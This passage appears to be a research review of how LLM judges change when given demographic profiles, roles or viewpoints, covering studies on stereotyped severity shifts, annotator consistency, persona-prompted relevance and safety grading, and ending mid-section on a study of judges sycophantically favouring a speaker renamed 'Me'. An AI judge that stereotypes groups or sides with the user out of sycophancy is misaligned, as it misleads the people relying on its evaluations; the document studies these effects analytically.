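When given no profile, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian annotators. Across the three tasks combined, every model was closest to people with a college degree. The models matched men and women about equally well. Most base models were closest to the oldest annotators, and most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

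These defaults were less uniform within single tasks. On offensiveness, nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to people with at most a high-school education. The size of the racial gaps is hard to interpret because many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, and a single rating is harder to match than a spread of several. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept just one random rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, and a few reversed among the base models, but every instruction-tuned model was still closer to White annotators.

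### When a profile moves the judge away

Adding a profile improved ten of the eleven base models, by an average of 0.014. Among the instruction-tuned models, it helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five, so the average effect was close to zero. But the instruction-tuned judges moved towards White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, and away from Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees.

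The largest loss for a single trait was 0.033, for Black annotators. Since the scale has four steps, this is like moving 13% of the probability one step in the wrong direction. On offensiveness alone, the loss was 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women, the latter like moving about 35% of the probability one step. On politeness, there was no loss for any minority group. Stating the profile as an interview answer ("I am White") made the results worse, and the effect on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups.

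Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far each group's mean rating differed from the mean of all annotators with how far the group's profile shifted the judges' ratings. Both differences are on the same scale from 0 to 1, and they would be similar for a faithful judge.

| Task and group | Real difference | Shift in instruction-tuned judges |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
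| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |

The researchers conclude that the profile triggers a stereotype. The figures for women support this well, because the judges predicted that women would take more offence and the women in the data did not. The evidence from Black annotators is less clear. The judges were right to raise their ratings but overshot by 0.028. If they had started at the average human level, this would still have brought them closer to Black annotators. But their match worsened by nearly as much as their ratings rose, which suggests that they rated the comments too severely even without the profile. A developer could perhaps correct the judge's general severity before adding the profile, although the researchers did not test this.

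Much of the effect looks like a severity shift, in which a profile raises or lowers a judge's ratings overall. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a judge's ratings, the less they matched the group's (correlation −0.93). On politeness, raising the ratings improved the match, because the judges had rated emails too low and most profiles raised those ratings. Yet only 5 of the 11 profiles moved politeness ratings in the direction of the group's real difference. These averages do not show whether the judges also ranked the texts differently.

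Each base model has the same size and family as its instruction-tuned partner. Profiles moved the base models towards every group on average, so something in the later training probably causes the uneven effects, though the comparison doesn't show which stage of that training is responsible. Without a profile, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher in s than the base models, a difference far larger than any average profile effect, so the base models are not obviously better judges. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles than small ones. None of the 23 models was a frontier model.

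### Asking for a percentage instead

Other evidence is much more favorable to the judges. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, instead of telling them to answer as a member. For each of 120 comments, they compared the estimates with direct answers from at least 50 group members. Single estimates from GPT models had smaller errors than estimates from individual people, including members of the group.

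A model's estimate was also about as accurate as the average of three to five direct answers from women. This sounds more impressive than it is. Suppose half of all women would call a comment toxic. One woman's yes or no is then always 50 points away from the true share, with a squared error of 0.25, and the average of four women's answers has an expected squared error of 0.0625. A model that is always 25 points off does equally well. In general, with bias μ and variance V, the model beats a single answer whenever

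$$\mu^2 + V < f(1-f)$$

where f is the true share of the group that would say yes. Models have an advantage because their estimates hardly vary, so they can afford quite a large bias.

These results are compatible with those of Occhipinti and colleagues, because a judge can estimate a group's ratings better than a human guesser and still get worse when given a profile. Amin and colleagues also found similar limits. Errors grew as groups became smaller or more specific, and people were better than most models at telling which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Identifying those differences comes closest to what a standpoint instruction requires, since a judge can be accurate about two groups by giving nearly the same answer for both.

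The wording of the question probably matters too. "What share of landlords would prefer this letter?" is a factual question about landlords, while "you are a landlord" encourages the model to play a role. Asking for a percentage doesn't guarantee a good estimate, however. When Amin and colleagues switched on the models' reasoning modes, estimates often got worse because the models shifted from predicting what people would say to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

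### Learning from a person's own judgments

If descriptions of a person give too little detail, the person's past choices may work better. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators. They compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could prefer either one or stay neutral. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained each decision aloud. To predict a new judgment, the judge received up to eight examples from the same annotator, with or without the explanations. It first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference, and then which response they would prefer.

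The best overall setup used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| With eight examples and explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| All four models and setups, average without examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| All four models and setups, average with examples | 48.0% | 51.0% |

Explanations helped the most, while records of mouse movements and clicks tended to reduce accuracy. But explanations took about five minutes per comparison, while the judgment itself took under one.

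Some of this gain is not specific to the individual annotator. Annotators stayed neutral on 44% of the harmlessness comparisons, while the judges without examples did so on about 2% or less, so almost anyone's examples could have taught them to be neutral more often. He and colleagues therefore compared each annotator's own examples with examples from other annotators. The annotator's own examples were better by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the judges did learn something about the individual. The advantage was absent or small with one example and clearer with four or eight.

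Averaged over all setups, the judges did not do statistically significantly better than a rule that always predicts the annotator's own most frequent answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted the annotator's exact answer about 36% of the time. A judge that always followed the majority would score zero on these cases, but random guessing among three answers would score 33%.

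This experiment also does not show whether examples work better than descriptions, because the judge without examples had no description. The scores are not comparable with those of Dong and colleagues, whose judges chose between two options instead of three. A fair test would give the same judge a description of a landlord, a few of that landlord's past choices, or both, and compare its predictions on the same new letters.

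### Experts and crowdworkers

A judge without a stated standpoint can also side with one group of people over another. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. In 2,885 of these comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of those 2,885 and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

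Three open models then judged a sample of 2,500 comparisons, each in both orders. On the comparisons where a judge was consistent across the two orders, all three agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Over the whole sample the difference was between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the interval reached zero. The cause is unknown. Jha suggests that these models may have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during training, but could not check this without access to the training data.

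A reward model trained on verdicts like these would learn the same lean, since it learns from each comparison separately. The choice of annotators may not matter to someone who only wants to rank a few chatbots, and in this dataset it did not change the order of the six. But with ten chatbots spread over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change places.

The judge's output format mattered far more than who the annotators were. Jha held the prompt, temperature and random seed fixed and changed only the output format, from a small structured record to a bare digit. The judge gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 comparisons. It reversed the winner in 149 cases, 146 of them from A to B. If prompts for two standpoints also used different output formats, the effect of the format could easily be mistaken for an effect of the standpoint.

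### Whether people have a stable judgment to match

These comparisons all assume that people's answers are worth matching. In the same dataset, the two experts on each comparison disagreed half the time. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that human feedback may not reflect genuine preferences, and notes that people often disagree with themselves too. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that respondents will answer questions they have no opinion on. People also form preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, and may interpret a word like "helpful" differently.

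One annotator in PRISM rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing in different words. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from this dataset, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the requests.

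Consider a test that compares the choices of a judge prompted to evaluate as a landlord with those of real landlords. If the landlords would choose differently next week, a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the judge represents them badly. A perfect match wouldn't prove much either if the judge and the landlords were both responding to the same incidental detail of wording. This is a serious objection to treating any single set of human answers as the truth.

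The evidence does not show that such answers are mostly noise, though. When the same person rated two near-identical exchanges in PRISM, the ratings were within 15 points of each other four times out of five. In the second dataset, 36% of pairs were further apart than that, but more than half of those observations come from requests that differ in meaning and should receive different ratings. For the equivalent requests, 71% of the ratings were within 15 points and 17% were more than 30 apart, although these figures are based on only three pairs of requests.

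The changed majorities may also have another explanation. The consistent annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever they think, because their ratings can hardly vary. Removing the inconsistent annotators may therefore select for severity as much as for genuine preferences.

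An unstable preference can still be real. A landlord who would choose letter A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and a judge can try to match it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people form on the spot, provided the variation comes from weighing different legitimate concerns. They do not accept it where there is no preference, or where the variation follows the wording or the order of the options. Averaging over many landlords would remove random changes of mind but keep any effect of wording that they all share.

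A practical answer is to show the same landlords some of the same pairs again later and measure how often they repeat their choices. If a landlord chooses A with probability p each time, the chance a of giving the same answer twice, and the highest rate m at which any judge could match one of those answers, are

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad m = \max(p,\,1-p) = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With p at 0.75, the landlord repeats a choice 62.5% of the time, and the best possible judge matches it 75% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with a person more often than the person agrees with themselves. If p varies from pair to pair, the highest possible match rate is somewhat lower than the formula gives. He and colleagues did not retest their annotators, so nobody knows how far their best score of 58% was from the highest possible.

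Some of the repeats should also reword the question and swap the order of the letters, because repeating the pairs in the same words would not show how wording affects the answers. How often each landlord gives the same answer across those versions is the fairest standard for a judge tested with the same changes.

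## Experiments that change the judge's assigned role

Telling a judge that it is a Black or an Asian annotator often raised or lowered its ratings without bringing them closer to the ratings given by Black or Asian annotators. Other experiments keep the material fixed and either tell the judge facts about the user or give it an occupation or task, such as strict reviewer, manager or search-quality rater. These changes make little difference to a capable judge when the question has a checkable answer, but a large difference when the question is how well a text suits a particular reader.

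### When the judge already has the answer

The six personas in *SLMJury* changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points, while the lenient persona lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's by about ten points. The task helps explain why the personas had so little effect on a strong judge. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and a student's answer, with instructions to compare the final answers and ignore the reasoning. A "highly critical academic reviewer" and a "supportive teacher" should make that comparison in the same way, as should the persona closest to a user's standpoint, which rewards answers that solve the user's problem.

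The judges gave their verdicts either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between each judge's best and worst personas.

| Judge | Immediate verdict | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.06 | 11.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.49 | 6.15 |

Reasoning made three judges more sensitive to the persona and two less so. Phi-4-mini had the largest drop, 11.9 points, when it was assigned the role of a strict reviewer and reasoned first, apparently because it became less likely to accept correct answers.

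The accuracy of Qwen3-4B's immediate verdicts rose under all six personas, from 87.6% to between 88.4% and 89.7%. The strict and lenient personas both helped, although they give opposite advice. The extra instructions may therefore have mattered more than the role they described.

A judge's accuracy can stay steady across personas while its individual verdicts change. Qwen3-14B was wrong on more than 10% of items under every persona, so if two personas led to errors on entirely different items, over a fifth of its verdicts would differ between them. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found changes on this scale even when the instructions stayed the same. GPT-4.1 compared two models' responses to 500 prompts, and in an unchanged rerun the result (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because changes in opposite directions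 mostly cancelled out.

Yorke then altered the instructions and subtracted the changes that rerunning alone would produce. Criteria that put accuracy first changed the result on a further 6.7% of prompts. Describing the task as coding assistance changed it on 3.8%, mostly mathematics prompts, for which the description was false. Both effects are far smaller than the effect of rerunning alone.

Even two descriptions of the same role can lead to different verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared "You are an impartial judge" with a request to act as "a fair and unbiased evaluator", running each prompt 20 times. The majority verdict changed on several of the ten questions. The sample is small, and the second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, which may have affected the verdicts more than the reworded role did.

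### Roles for judging search results

Whether a document is relevant to a search is more open to opinion than whether two answers match. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) had six models grade documents for 54 short, mostly factual queries and 86 longer, more open ones. The baseline was UMBRELA, a standard prompt for grading relevance. To assign a role, they added "You are acting as" and a description before this prompt and changed nothing else. Every judge read the same short summary of each document.

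For the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?", the roles included a single parent whose child is stressed by too many tests, a sociology professor, and a designer of nightclub interiors. The researchers chose the designer because that role is unrelated to the topic. They also used two roles for every query, someone who checks evidence and a professional search-quality rater.

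Most of the stronger models gave grades close to the baseline's in every role, although GPT-4o's moved further. The roles did not reliably improve agreement with human assessors, and GPT-4o agreed with the assessors less under every role, on both sets of queries. Qwen-2.5-72B did improve on the factual queries, but its best role, which beat the baseline on 74% of those queries, was one of the deliberately unrelated ones. That gain is therefore unlikely to come from insight into what the searcher wanted. The comparison also doesn't measure how faithfully the models represented their roles, since the human assessors were not the parents and professors the models were imitating.

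Researchers use such grades to rank search systems by how well they place relevant documents in the first ten results. With LLaMA-3.1-70B as judge, Kendall's tau between its ranking of the systems and the human ranking stayed between 0.91 and 0.96 under every role, compared with 0.93 and 0.90 at baseline on the two sets. LLaMA-3.1-8B was much less stable, and its tau on the factual queries fell from 0.90 to between 0.63 and 0.85. For the stronger models, a role mostly changed the judge's severity, raising or lowering all the systems' scores together.

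Averaged over the six models, assigning the judge the role of an unrelated professional moved a system by 2.3 places in the ranking on the factual queries and 2.7 on the open ones. But the search-quality rater role, which adds almost nothing to the baseline prompt, moved systems by 2.1 and 1.4 places. Nearly all the movement on the factual queries could therefore come from changes in the prompt's wording.

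The direction of the movements also gives little sign of a real change in preference. On the factual queries there were 472 combinations of a system and a role, and in only seven did all six models move the system the same way. If every model moved every system up or down at random, the expected number would be

$$472 \times 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 15$$

The figure expected by chance is actually lower, because systems often stayed where they were. But seven is still too few to suggest that a role usually favours particular systems.

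### Explanations for developers and end users

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, studied explanations of model predictions, where who the reader is should matter more. They trained models to predict outcomes such as whether a customer would leave a phone company, and explained the predictions with five standard methods. Among these, SHAP and LIME list how much each input contributed to a prediction, while DiCE lists changes to the inputs that would have altered it. GPT-5.4 rated nearly 2,500 text explanations for eight qualities on a scale from 1 to 7, in each of four roles: machine learning developer, data scientist, manager, and end user with no technical background.

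They summarised the effect of the role with omega squared, an estimate of how much of the variation in ratings goes with the group a rating belongs to. With k groups, its usual form is

$$\omega^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{between}} - (k-1)\,MS_{\text{within}}}{SS_{\text{total}} + MS_{\text{within}}}$$

SS_total is the sum of the squared distances between each rating and the overall average. SS_between is the same sum with each rating replaced by its group's average, and MS_within is the variance that remains inside the groups. The subtraction removes the differences between groups that chance alone would produce. A value of 0 means that knowing the role doesn't help predict the rating, and a value of 1 means that the role determines the rating.

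| Quality | Omega squared for the role | Omega squared for the explanation method |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.711 | 0.189 |
| Interpretability | 0.630 | 0.135 |
| Clarity | 0.596 | 0.109 |
| Actionability | 0.467 | 0.323 |
| Trust calibration | 0.304 | 0.519 |
| Task adequacy | 0.214 | 0.653 |
| Faithfulness | 0.071 | 0.869 |
| Transparency | 0.037 | 0.814 |

Ratings of how easy an explanation is to follow depended mainly on the judge's assigned role, while ratings of how well it reveals the model's workings depended mainly on the explanation itself.

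The reported gaps imply average simplicity ratings of about 3.8 for the end user, 5.1 for the manager, 5.5 for the data scientist and 5.6 for the developer. The variance among the four averages is 0.54 and the variance of all the ratings is 0.90, so the role accounts for about 60% of the variance in simplicity ratings. The same calculation for transparency gives about 2%. The published values of 0.711 for simplicity and 0.037 for transparency are therefore probably somewhat high as shares of variance, but the contrast between the two qualities is just as strong.

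The wording of the questions explains some of this contrast. The judge rated simplicity by how intuitive the explanation was "for you", whereas the transparency question was about the model's inner workings and didn't mention a reader. The end-user prompt also described someone who wants "a clear, simple explanation", which is close to an instruction to judge those qualities strictly. But the clarity question didn't mention the reader either, and its ratings changed almost as much as the simplicity ratings.

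The judge gave its lowest ratings on most qualities in the end-user role, and this held broadly across the five methods. This looks like a general shift toward harsher ratings, although its size depended on the quality. In the data-scientist role, the judge rated simplicity 1.75 points higher than in the end-user role, but rated trust calibration (how well an explanation helps someone trust the model the right amount) slightly lower.

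Omega squared for the role doesn't measure whether the order of the methods changed. Suppose the developer rates two methods 6 and 5. An end user who rates them 4 and 3 keeps the order, and one who rates them 3 and 4 reverses it, but both average 3.5, so the role has the same average effect. Distinguishing these cases requires a test of the interaction between role and method, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues tested role and method separately. They found that the gaps between roles varied from method to method, so some methods may have changed order, most likely on clarity and simplicity, where the methods' scores were close together.

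Forty-eight participants rated a few of the explanations, and their average ratings correlated at 0.69 with the judge's. But the judge's ratings were averages over all four roles, so nobody compared real end users with the end-user role, and the correlation doesn't show whether the roles were realistic.

Other judges may not respond to the roles in the same way. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 repeated GPT-5.4's ratings, the three judges agreed moderately on transparency, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.67. On interpretability, GPT-5.4's and Claude's ratings again correlated at 0.67, but Mistral's correlations with them were only 0.18 and −0.02. The role strongly influenced GPT-5.4's interpretability ratings, so Mistral probably applied the roles differently or largely ignored them.

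### The same advice for different users

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) gave the judge facts about the user instead of a role. They collected advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 48 questions about health and money, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive. The questions contained no personal details. People who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, describing each one's circumstances, including income, debts, health and family.

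OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each response from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for an unspecified person and then for particular clients. Before scoring, it assessed how likely and how severe harm would be, and how good the response's safeguards were.

| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
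| Finance, Gemini | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Finance, Claude | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Gemini | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Health, Claude | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the score for the same advice dropped from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the client's profile. One client asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The response recommended eating a bit less and weighing oneself once or twice a week. This ordinary advice scored 5 without a profile. The client was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, and tracking her weight could trigger a relapse.

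A second case is less convincing. A single father who earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on credit cards asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the response's first step is to put the money in savings, at about 4% interest, while he pays more than 20% on his debt. But the next step is to pay off high-interest debt, and a month's delay would cost him only about $50.

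Part of the effect comes from the scoring rules. The prompt with the profile also let the judge subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. That rule alone could account for the higher scores at low vulnerability, which rose by at most 0.74. Scores at high vulnerability fell by 1.8 to 2.2 points, so a drop of roughly one point would remain even if the judge always deducted the full point. No clinicians or financial advisers rated the responses, so the right size of the drop is unknown.

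GPT-5 ranked first, Gemini second and Claude third in every column, so the result is a severity shift at the level of models. The ranking of individual responses could still change. For example, a response that begins by asking about eating disorders might score below a detailed diet plan for most people but well above it for the 17-year-old.

The scores also suggest that a judge with no user profile assumes someone in fairly comfortable circumstances. Without a profile, a consistent judge should give roughly the average score over everyone likely to ask. The judge's score without a profile is higher than the unweighted average of the three vulnerability levels, by 0.4 to 0.5 points on finance and 0.8 to 1.0 on health. The higher score would be right if most people who ask are in comfortable circumstances, but the study didn't measure who asks.

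### What users could disclose themselves

Real users often mention some of their circumstances, which could improve both the advice and the judgment. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question, collected new advice and had o3 rate it again. They took the facts from two rankings. For each topic, 100 regular chatbot users ranked what they would be likely to mention, and ten professionals ranked what mattered most for safe advice. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance, and the choice of list made no significant difference.

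When the question included five facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between ratings with and without the full profile also shrank, from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 on finance. On health, it fell from about 2.2 to 1.4 for Claude's advice and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini's.

Kempermann and colleagues conclude that realistic disclosure is not enough, which their evidence supports well for health but less well for finance. Judging by their figures, they averaged absolute differences, and ordinary variation between two ratings keeps such an average above zero even if the profile adds nothing. In finance, after five facts were disclosed, the remaining gap for highly vulnerable clients was about the same as the gap for clients with low vulnerability, so disclosure had removed nearly all of the extra gap associated with vulnerability.

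### Values and information

These experiments change two different parts of a standpoint. One is what its holder values, and the other is what the judge knows about the situation. If θ stands for the user's possible circumstances, I for the judge's information and v for the value of response y to the holder of the standpoint, the judge's score can be written

$$S(y) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid I)\; v(y, \theta)$$

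Kempermann and colleagues mainly changed I. The judge assessed the user's safety with or without a profile, but the profile specified which circumstances applied. Most of the *SLMJury* personas were meant to change v by giving more weight to rigour or practicality. The end-user role in the study of explanations changed both I and v, since the end user lacks technical knowledge and wants simplicity. Either change could have lowered the ratings.

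A developer can separate the two by varying them independently. With the deposit letters, where A hides the damage and B admits it, the likely choices are:

| | The judge has only the tenant's message | The judge also knows that the landlord has dated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's values | A | B |
| Landlord's values | B | B |

The photographs change the tenant's choice without changing what the tenant wants. A developer who compared only the top left and bottom right cells might attribute the change in verdict from A to B to the landlord's values, although the photographs alone would have changed it.

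Extra information can also make a judge unfair to the model that wrote the response. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini could not have known that the person asking about weight loss was recovering from anorexia. A low score is still a reasonable estimate of the danger to her, but a model trained on that score could not learn to tailor advice to facts it never receives. It could raise its score only by asking about the user's circumstances or by adding safeguards for everybody, and those safeguards might make simple answers long and cautious.

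### Which questions respond to a role

Roles and profiles have the most effect when the right answer depends on the reader, as with simplicity and personal safety. They have the least effect when the answer can be determined from the material, as when a judge compares a student's result with the correct one. Their effect on judgments of search relevance falls in between. The table classifies the results by four outcomes: rewording, severity shift, reordering with fidelity, and reordering without fidelity.

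| Experiment | Best classification | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| *SLMJury*, strongest judges | No clear change, which is correct for a factual question | Whether individual verdicts or reasons changed |
| *SLMJury*, LLaMA-3.1-8B as lenient teacher | Severity shift, with more wrong answers accepted | Whether real lenient teachers would accept them |
| Mohtadi and colleagues, stronger models | Mostly severity shift | Repeated runs, and grades from people in those roles |
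| Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues | Severity shift that varies by quality | The order of methods within each role, and ratings from real end users |
| Kempermann and colleagues | Severity shift across the three models | The order of individual responses, and ratings from clinicians and advisers |

None of these experiments shows a judge reordering responses as people in its assigned role would, and their designs made such an effect hard to detect. Four of the five rows use accuracy or average scores, which can keep the same order even when the ranking of individual responses changes. Where the researchers compared the judges with people, those people did not hold the assigned roles.

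## Experiments on participant, observer and impartial viewpoints

Instructing a judge to evaluate as a party to a dispute should change its verdicts more than giving it a job title such as strict reviewer or search-quality rater, because the parties have something to gain from the verdict. A developer can state a party's viewpoint in the prompt, as in "judge as the landlord would", but the judge can also pick one up from the material it evaluates. For example, a tenant who asks a chatbot for a letter writes "I" and "my landlord", so the judge reads the whole story in the tenant's words. If narration alone sways a judge, even one given no viewpoint may already lean towards the user.

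Most experiments on these viewpoints use moral and social conflicts. The models judge who is to blame, whether an argument is persuasive or whether to report a crime. They rarely compare two responses from an assistant, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy.

### Taking a side in a quarrel

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, asked language models to rate blame in 131 accounts of everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The scale ran from 1 (strongly blame the poster) to 5 (strongly blame the others). The researchers picked quarrels that divide human readers, whose average rating for each was 3.

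In most of the study, the models judged as outsiders. In a smaller test, they were prompted to imagine being either the narrator or the narrator's opponent. The table gives average ratings over 100 simulated personas.

| Viewpoint | GPT-4o | LLaMA-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted blame to the other side. The two parties' average ratings are about 1.5 points apart on a scale with four steps, and they fall on opposite sides of 3, where blame passes from one party to the other. On average, then, the ratings differ in who is blamed, not only in how severely. The averages don't show how many of the quarrels had their verdict reversed.

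The personas, which combined age, gender, country, class, politics and personality, had a weaker effect than telling GPT-4o which party it was. They changed how much it blamed the author, but the average for every group stayed below 3.

Part of the change in ratings between roles could come from the format. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, GPT-4o's average outsider rating changed by only 0.13, far less than either role changed it. LLaMA's changed by 0.34, nearly as much as the 0.43-point gap between its outsider and opponent ratings.

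The human ratings came from readers of the forum, so nobody knows whether real narrators and their opponents would blame each other this much. Someone who asks strangers whether they were wrong may already suspect that they were, so a model playing that person could easily be more partisan than the person was.

### Hearing an argument as its target or as an observer

People on ChangeMyView, another Reddit forum, post an opinion, invite objections and formally acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the poster and the other had not. Eight models judged every reply separately under two prompts. One prompt told the model to act as the poster and asked whether the reply had changed its view. The other told it to act as "an impartial external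 observer" and predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

All eight models accepted fewer arguments as observers. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed the most. In the poster's role, 8.0% of its verdicts wrongly rejected a successful reply and 37.6% wrongly accepted a failed one. In the observer's role, the figures were 38.2% and 8.6%. Half of the replies had succeeded, so the share it accepted was

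$$(50 - 8.0) + 37.6 = 79.6\% \text{ as the poster}, \qquad (50 - 38.2) + 8.6 = 20.4\% \text{ as the observer}$$

Its accuracy hardly moved, from 54.4% to 53.2%. The two roles led to different verdicts on about 59% of replies, and the acceptance rate fell by about 59 percentage points, so practically every changed verdict must have gone from "persuaded" to "not persuaded", which is a shift in severity. GLM-4.7 already rejected about two-thirds of replies when judging as the poster, and it gave the same verdict in both roles 90% of the time.

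The shift varied with the type of argument. Averaged over the models, acceptance fell by 23.5 to 26.0 points for replies that appealed to reason, alone or along with emotion or credibility. For replies that relied only on emotion, credibility or both, it fell by 13.9 to 19.7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the observer's role does more than raise the threshold for acceptance equally for all arguments. But fewer than 3% of the replies made no appeal to reason, so the smaller drops are based on few replies. The ranking of strategies by persuasiveness also stayed largely the same.

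The comparison also changes the question the model answers. As the poster, the model makes a decision, while as an observer it predicts someone else's. An observer might find an argument excellent and still doubt that it will persuade a stubborn stranger. Chen and colleagues suggest another cause: when the model role-plays the poster, the user's message puts the objection to it directly, which invites agreement. Their design can't separate the two explanations.

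Models playing the participant, here the poster, agreed only slightly with the real posters, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18.

### What is right, what people do, and what the model would do

A developer who wants a judge to take the landlord's standpoint can ask it which letter a landlord should prefer, which letter landlords do prefer, or which letter it would choose if it were the landlord. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests three similar questions. In its stories, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models answered one of three questions about each story: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?" The 1,296 prompts also varied the severity of the crime and the wording.

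The models favoured reporting more than 90% of the time, both when asked what is right and when asked what they themselves would decide. They predicted that people would report only about half the time. These predictions also depended much more on how close the witness was to the culprit than the models' other answers did.

The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. In one story, the witness's best friend burgles a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right because it protects others and maintains justice. It also answered that people in that situation do not report, because loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend hold them back. A count of moral vocabulary showed the same pattern across the models. Their predictions of what people do contained more words about loyalty than their judgments of what is right.

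A judge asked "you are the landlord, which letter do you choose?" may therefore pick the letter it rates as proper, even if landlords usually choose another. This is another reason, besides the results of Amin and colleagues, to ask what landlords do. However, it is uncertain how accurate the predictions about reporting were. They correlated strongly with four annotators' answers on 80 stories, but the annotators had decided whether the crime should be reported, not whether people do report it.

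Third-person wording can also strengthen the effect of an instruction about values. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) prompted models to adopt a moral outlook and measured how far their political positions moved. With utilitarian values, the average shift was 3.67 under first-person framing and 5.37 under third-person framing. A larger shift isn't necessarily more faithful, since real utilitarians may not hold such distinctive political views.

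A model's stated decision may also differ from what it does when it has to act. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in the position of android characters in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, with pictures, dialogue and a memory of earlier events. Three-quarters of the models behaved significantly differently in these scenes than in a text-only version of the same dilemma. The difference may not be due to viewpoint alone, because the scenes also added pictures and richer context.

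### When one speaker becomes "Me"

A judge can favour one party without being told to. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton used arguments between Wikipedia editors that human annotators had labelled as ending in a personal attack. Each conversation has two to nine speakers, who all appear under their usernames in the neutral version. For each of the other versions, the researchers changed only one speaker's username, replacing it with "Me" in both the transcript and the answer options.

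Four judges (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4.1-mini) answered three questions, which run from fact to opinion:

- **Detection:** Does the conversation end in a personal attack?
- **Identification:** Who made the attack?
- **Blame:** Whose behaviour was more problematic?

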